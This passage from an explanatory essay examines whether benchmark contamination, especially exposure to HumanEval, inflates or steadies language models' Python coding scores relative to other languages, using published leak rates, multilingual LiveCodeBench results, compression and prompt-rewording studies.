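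Recent studies disagree about whether scores drop on problems from after a model's training cutoff. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on crashes in the Linux kernel. For crashes that developers had fixed before the model's January 2025 cutoff, it had a 6.9% advantage in resolving the crash and a 22.7% advantage in producing a fix equivalent to the developers' own. The larger second figure is a sign that the model remembered those fixes, because if the older bugs had only been easier, we would expect more working fixes of every kind. But an easy bug may also have fewer possible fixes, which would make matching ones more common.

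*InteractBench* (2026) found no sharp drop in scores for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or three other models on contest problems where a program has to request information as it runs. But its curves show the average score on all problems from a given year onwards. If a model scored 60% on problems from before its cutoff and 50% on later ones, that average would fall gradually towards 50% as older problems dropped out. The smooth curves therefore can't rule out an effect of exposure to the problems.

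Another approach is to rewrite problems before testing models on them, as *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) does with LiveCodeBench problems from September 2024 to April 2025. It changes the text but keeps the formal task the same, so a drop in scores after rewriting can't come from a harder task, though it can come from a less clear description.

### What each comparison controls

| Comparison | What stays the same | What can still differ |
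|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and LBPP | Language and general format | Difficulty and topics |
| HumanEval and reworded versions | The task and its solution | Clarity of the wording, and memory of the solution |
| HumanEval and EvoEval's Subtle set | Topic and approximate difficulty | Confusion with the original problem |
| Contest problems before and after a cutoff | The model and the source of the problems | Difficulty over time |
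| The same, relative to models with later cutoffs | The model, the source and most changes in difficulty | How strongly each model reacts to harder problems |

The last comparison is the most convincing, but nobody can apply it to HumanEval because all 164 problems came out in July 2021, before the cutoff of every model in current use. Estimating any inflation directly would require new problems that match HumanEval's in style and difficulty. LBPP's problems match in style but are harder, and the reworded problems may still be familiar to models, though their difficulty is right.

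## Whether familiarity makes Python look stronger or steadier than other languages

Language models tend to score higher in Python than in other programming languages, and HumanEval may be part of the reason. Its problems and solutions are in Python, so a model that trained on them should improve most in that language. Alternatively, models may really be better at Python because they train on more of it. If so, they should still score higher in Python on problems they haven't seen.

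When most well-known coding tests are in Python, developers have a reason to add Python exercises to their training data, and a model trained on those exercises will also do better on new Python problems. The tests' popularity would then have improved models' Python skills without inflating their scores. Researchers can test the narrower claim that exposure to particular problems gives Python an advantage that other languages don't get.

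### Comparing two leads

A Python lead on HumanEval proves nothing by itself, since a model that is better at Python would also have one. We need to compare Python's lead on familiar problems with its lead on unseen ones. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Problems | Python | Java | Python's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Unseen | 60 | 55 | 5 |

The model scores lower in both languages on the unseen problems, perhaps only because those problems are harder. Python's five-point lead on them can't come from exposure, so we can treat it as the model's real advantage in Python. Python's lead on the familiar problems is ten points, and exposure could explain the extra five.

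Unfortunately, 164 problems are too few to detect a gap of that size. If each of the four scores comes from a separate set of 164 problems, the standard error of the extra gap is

√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 164)

or about 6.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 13. Using the same problems in both languages helps, because a problem that is hard in Python is usually hard in Java too. If the correlation between a model's results in the two languages were 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 4.8 points, still almost as large as the gap itself. With separate sets, each would need more than 1,100 problems before a five-point gap became significant.

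Difficulty alone can also change Python's lead, though the comparison assumes it doesn't. If the new problems were so hard that the model solved none in either language, the lead would be zero. A smaller lead on harder problems is therefore only weak evidence of exposure.

### The same new problems in twelve languages

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends LiveCodeBench, the collection of dated contest problems, from Python to eleven other languages. It converts the LeetCode problems, which require a Python function, to a format in which a program reads its input as text and prints its answer. Programs in any language can do this, so no code needed translating. A test that calls a function with 5 and 2 and checks that it returns 10 becomes one that supplies the line "5 2" and checks that the program prints "10". The model gets the same problem description for every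 language, except for the language's name.

They tested 24 open models, counting two of them twice because they ran each at two levels of reasoning effort. The main results cover problems published from February to May 2025. The published percentages fit a set of 131 problems, and each score is an average over ten runs. Here are six of the models:

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
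| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 49.4 | 47.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 18.3 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41.8 | 16.3 | 24.9 | 34.5 | 3.7 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 22.1 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 21.6 | 21.8 |

Averaged over all the models, Python came first with 48%, followed by Java and C++ with about 44%. Scala was last, below 29%.

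Leaked problems can't easily explain Python's lead. Most of the models with a listed training cutoff have one of November 2024 or earlier, before any of these problems appeared. The exceptions are the GPT-OSS models, whose listed cutoff of August 2025 is the date OpenAI released them, so their data probably ended earlier. Several other models, including OpenReasoning-Nemotron, have no listed cutoff, so we can't rule out exposure for them.

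Ivanova and colleagues conclude that models consistently do better in Python than in other languages and have trained on much more of it, particularly when learning to reason. But most of Python's lead over Java and C++ comes from four models. Two are Nvidia's Nemotron models, and two are smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. Without these four, the average score is 47.2% in Python, 46.3% in Java and 46.1% in C++. In half of the 24 cases, the model did better in C++ or Java than in Python, and the five with the highest average across all twelve languages did slightly better in C++ than in Python.

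Python's lead over less common languages is more widespread. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores 26 points higher in Python than in Rust. It scores three points higher than GPT-OSS-120B in Python but 23 points lower in Rust, so the model with the better Python score may be worse in another language.

OpenReasoning-Nemotron has the largest gap, scoring 64% in Python and 3% in Rust. With ten attempts per problem, it solved 84% at least once in Python and 18% in Rust. It could clearly work out solutions to many problems for which it couldn't write a working Rust program. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of explicit training in other languages. They also found far more compilation errors in C++, Java, Rust and Go than in Python, because a compiler rejects a program with a missing import or a mismatched type before it runs.

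Such gaps aren't inevitable. At medium effort, GPT-OSS-120B scored between 66% and 72% in ten of the twelve languages. The test set-up may partly explain its lower scores in C# (57%) and Scala (54%). The appendix lists Scala 2.11.8, which dates from 2016, and Mono, an older system for running C#, so correct code written for a newer version of either language could fail to compile. But the main text lists different versions for several languages, including a newer system for C#, and it isn't clear which ones the researchers used.

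These results support the view that models are better at Python because of their training, at least for some models and languages. They don't show how much HumanEval encouraged that training. They also leave out commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were among the strongest in 2026 and may perform more evenly across languages.

### Did exposure help Python most?

*Multi-LCB* lists "language-specific contamination" among its main findings, but its evidence doesn't show that contamination differs by language. The main chart of scores over time averages all twelve languages. An appendix plots each language separately. There, Ivanova and colleagues describe the decline on newer problems as universal and take this as a sign of systematic causes "rather than language-specific issues". They add that the newer problems may also be harder.

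We can check this with their results for 17 models on both the newest problems and the full set of 1,055, which goes back to 2023. If exposure had helped Python in particular, Python scores should have fallen more than scores in other languages on the newest problems.

| Language | All problems | Newest problems | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 45.8 | 34.0 | 26% |
| Rust | 36.6 | 27.4 | 25% |
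| Python | 59.0 | 44.8 | 24% |
| Java | 52.8 | 40.9 | 23% |
| C++ | 52.2 | 40.9 | 22% |
| Go | 35.1 | 28.5 | 19% |
| Kotlin | 37.2 | 33.4 | 10% |

Scores in JavaScript, TypeScript, C# and PHP also fell by 21% to 24%, and in Scala by 17%. Python's fall is near the top of the range but doesn't stand out. Kotlin's fall is unusually small, though that could come from how the tests ran. Several models scored higher in Kotlin on the newest problems than on the full set, which would be odd if the newest problems were harder.

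In the same figures, Python leads Java by 6.1 points on all the problems and by 3.9 on the newest, a difference of about two points. Without the two Nemotron models, the leads are 2.8 and 1.3 points, a difference of 1.5. Each of the newest problems is worth 0.8 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and so could the greater difficulty of newer problems. If exposure to LiveCodeBench problems favoured Python over Java, the effect on the average score was probably small.

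LiveCodeBench uses contest problems, though, and people commonly post solutions to those in C++ and Java as well as Python, so having seen old problems could help a model in all three languages. HumanEval's original solutions are only in Python, so familiarity with them should help a model more in Python than in other languages.

The closest comparison for HumanEval comes from Afrin, Xu and Mastropaolo (2025), in *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?*, a study of model compression that happened to use two benchmarks in two languages. Its six models are three sizes each of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. One benchmark was HumanEval with its automatic translation into Java, and the other was McEval, a collection of problems that people wrote for many languages. Averaging the uncompressed models gives:

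| Benchmark | Python | Java | Python's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 49.2 | 39.8 | 9 |
| McEval | 27.0 | 37.7 | −11 |

Python leads Java by 9 points on HumanEval and trails it by 11 on McEval. This 20-point difference is in the direction that the familiarity claim predicts, but McEval supplied only 42 problems in Python and 53 in Java. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the difference could extend as much as 22 points either way, which would include zero.

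The McEval problems also aren't the same in the two languages. Afrin and colleagues removed eight of the 50 Python problems (16%) because they were the same as HumanEval problems or close to them. That was the right decision for a separate test, but if the eight were easy, as many HumanEval problems are, removing them made the Python set harder. The overlap also shows that a newer benchmark may not be an independent check on HumanEval scores.

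### Which languages' benchmarks leak most

If Python benchmarks appear in training data more often than others, Python scores could be more inflated. Zhou and colleagues report such a difference in StarCoder's training data, where on average 4.8% of the items in a Python benchmark had leaked, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++.

These averages give every benchmark equal weight, so a tiny one with many leaks can raise the average sharply. QuixBugs, with only 40 programs, had leaked completely. The other 35 Python benchmarks have an average leak rate of 2.0%. Java also has an outlier, BigCloneBench, with a leak rate of 55.7%. Without it, the Java average drops to 0.7%.

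One of the Python figures also appears to be wrong. For APPS, the table gives 108 leaked items and a rate of 10.8%, but 108 out of 10,000 is 1.08%. With this correction, the Python average without QuixBugs is about 1.8%.

Pooling all items instead of averaging across benchmarks changes how the languages rank by leak rate. About 1.9% of Java items had leaked (816 of 42,000), compared with 1.3% of Python items (606 of roughly 46,000) and 0.5% of C and C++ items (108 of 21,000). Java ranks first only because of BigCloneBench, which accounts for 508 of its leaks.

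The languages also have different kinds of benchmarks. The Python set includes SWE-bench and BugsInPy, which come from public GitHub projects, and these had high leak rates. It would be fairer to compare benchmarks with versions in all three languages:

| Benchmark | Python | Java | C and C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeEditorBench, fixing bugs | 10.7% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| CodeEditorBench, changed requirements | 7.2% | 9.9% | 8.3% |
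| CodeEditorBench, improving code | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| DebugBench | 0.02% | 0.14% | 0.5% |

Python has the highest rate in only one row. This is weak evidence that Python benchmarks leak more in general, since the apparent difference comes mostly from which benchmarks the researchers included.

Zhou and colleagues found three of HumanEval's original Python problems in StarCoder's data after filtering, but none of the Java or C++ translations. The difference is in the expected direction, but three is a very small number, and the translations first appeared in 2022, the last year the data covers, so copies had little time to spread. More recent training data might contain both the originals and the translations.

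### Why translated problems are an imperfect control

Knowledge of a solution can carry over from one language to another, as it did when training on C translations raised CodeLlama's Python scores. Because translated benchmarks contain the same problems in each language, the Java version of HumanEval may not be an unfamiliar test, and Python's lead over Java may not measure inflation.

Suppose a model would score 70% in Python and 65% in Java without exposure, and that exposure adds ten points in Python and seven in Java. The measured scores would be 80% and 72%, so Python's lead would grow from five points to eight. Even someone who knew the true lead would detect only three points of inflation, although the Python score would be ten points too high. If exposure added the same number of points in both languages, the lead wouldn't change.

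Translation can also change a problem's difficulty. Python lets a function return either a number or `None` without declaring this, while a Java program must declare a type that allows both. Some Python tests have no equivalent in other languages, such as those with whole numbers too large for another language's standard types. A model might lose points in Java because of these differences, which would make Python look favoured even if the model had never seen HumanEval.

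New problems written independently of any language, like those in Multi-LCB, avoid the first difficulty and most of the second. To isolate HumanEval's effect, researchers would need problems similar to HumanEval's in kind and difficulty, since contest problems test different skills. They would then need to test models on these problems in several languages and compare the results with scores on HumanEval and its translations.

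### Why a high score can look steady

The other half of the claim is that Python scores are more stable, meaning that they change less when the prompt, the random sampling or the model's numerical precision changes. Before comparing languages on this, we have to decide how to measure a change. Many studies use the relative drop:

relative drop = (score before − score after) / score before

Suppose a change to the prompt lowers a model's Python score from 90% to 85% and its C++ score from 40% to 35%. Both scores fall five points, but the relative drop is 5.6% in Python and 12.5% in C++, so Python looks more than twice as steady. C++ looks steadier if we compare failure rates instead, which rise by half in Python (from 10% to 15%) but only by a twelfth in C++ (from 60% to 65%).

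There is also a ceiling effect. A model that solves most problems easily can get somewhat worse and still solve nearly all of them. We can measure ability in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of solving a problem. If a disturbance lowers the log-odds by 0.5, a score of 50% drops to about 38%, a score of 90% to about 84% and a score of 98% to about 97%. The same disturbance therefore lowers the score by about 12 points in the middle of the scale but only about one point near the top.

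Familiarity could therefore make Python look steadier simply by pushing its score closer to 100%, even if memorised answers were no more robust than others. A fair comparison would match the languages on their starting scores, for example by using only problems that the model solves equally often in both.

Memorisation might also affect stability directly, though this is an inference that none of these studies tested. When a model has memorised a solution, it gives each token in it a very high probability. If the right token has a probability of 0.99 and a small error lowers its log-odds by 0.5, the probability falls only to about 0.98. If the model is working out an answer and gives the right token 0.55 and a wrong one 0.45, the same error lowers the right token to about 0.43, making the wrong one more likely. Memorised answers should therefore change less than others under repeated sampling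 and mild compression.

Rewording could make Python look less steady if the model relies on the original description to recall the solution. Tuned models' small losses on reworded HumanEval problems suggest that this can happen. If Python scores held up unusually well under compression but fell unusually far under rewording, that would point to memorisation. Greater skill in Python should make the scores steadier under both.

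Even this pattern would be hard to interpret, since a model can also be confident because a problem is easy. Compression might damage stored details more than general skill, in which case memorised answers would be lost first.

### Compression in Python and Java

Afrin and colleagues compared models that store each parameter in 16 bits with compressed versions that use only 4. The compression method looks at which parameters matter most when the model runs, and protects the most important 1% or so from rounding errors. The researchers wanted to know mainly whether compressed models write lower-quality code, but they also report pass@1. These are the averages for the six models:

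| Version | HumanEval, Python | HumanEval, Java | McEval, Python | McEval, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 49.2 | 39.8 | 27.0 | 37.7 |
| 4-bit | 46.3 | 38.8 | 27.5 | 41.0 |

On HumanEval, Python's score fell by nearly three points, a relative drop of about 6%, and Java's fell by one point, or about 3%. Python was therefore slightly less steady than Java on the test where familiarity should have made it steadier. On McEval, neither language's score fell.

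The losses in Python came almost entirely from DeepSeek-Coder, whose three sizes fell by four, six and six points on HumanEval. CodeLlama's two larger models gained a point each. This might mean that DeepSeek-Coder had memorised details that were lost in compression, but the evidence is weak because the two families were trained differently and nobody had predicted the pattern in advance.

The McEval results for Java show how noisy the figures are. Two of the DeepSeek-Coder models each scored 13 points higher after compression, from 47% to 60% and from 49% to 62%. Rounding a model's parameters is very unlikely to make it that much better at Java. On 53 problems, 13 points is only seven answers, and the researchers used settings that add a lot of randomness to each answer. The two-point difference between Python's loss and Java's on HumanEval is about three problems per model. To measure a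 difference that small, the researchers would have needed many answers per problem from each version.

### Rewording in Java, C++ and JavaScript

*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) measured how well models handle small changes to HumanEval prompts in Java, C++ and JavaScript. It left out Python because an earlier project, ReCode, had already covered it, so the study can't show whether Python is steadier than those languages.

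It is still useful for showing how such a comparison would work. Rabbi and colleagues started from HumanEval-X, the hand-translated version, and added hundreds of stricter tests per problem from EvalPlus. They had to correct 30 to 50 of the reference solutions in each language. They then applied four kinds of change:

- To the description, they made ten kinds of edit, including typing errors, synonyms and translation into another language and back.
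- They misspelled or restyled the function's name.
- In prompts that included part of the solution, they renamed variables or replaced one kind of loop with another.
- They changed the layout, for instance by adding blank lines.

In one example, CodeGen-6B correctly wrote a JavaScript function called `greatestCommonDivisor`. When the researchers changed one letter in the name, to `grewtestCommonDivisor`, the model wrote a different program that gave wrong answers.

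All six models, with up to about seven billion parameters, got worse in all three languages. The relative drop reached 90% in some cases, such as when the researchers changed the descriptions of Java problems given to InCoder-1B, the smallest model. Changes to layout and to the partial solutions generally caused smaller drops. Larger models weren't reliably steadier than smaller ones.

The size of the drop depended on both the language and the kind of change, so a single ranking of languages by stability would hide some of the variation. Java had that 90% drop, but its results improved slightly under a more lenient score when the researchers changed descriptions and function names.

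The strict score also exaggerates how much rewording hurts. The researchers made five altered versions of each prompt for each type of change and counted a problem as solved only if the model passed on all five, while the original prompt required only one pass. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each version would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Because the models' answers were slightly random, some of the measured drop would have appeared even if all five prompts had been identical to the original. The lenient score, which required three passes out of five, reduces this problem.

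Some of the altered prompts are also hard to understand, so a model that fails on them hasn't necessarily been relying on memory. In one request for strings with a certain prefix, an automatic tool inserted synonyms, so the prompt asked for strings that "start get down with a given impart prefix". Two people rated a sample of the altered prompts as very close in meaning to the originals, but their ratings agreed only weakly.

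Comparing these results with ReCode's Python results wouldn't settle the question about Python either, because ReCode used HumanEval's original, weaker tests and only some of the same models. Layout changes can also matter more in Python, where indentation is part of the program's meaning. To find out whether Python is steadier, researchers would have to test the same models in every language, with equally strict tests and similar starting scores. They would also need new problems, because a clear difference on HumanEval could come from either greater skill in Python or familiarity with the test.
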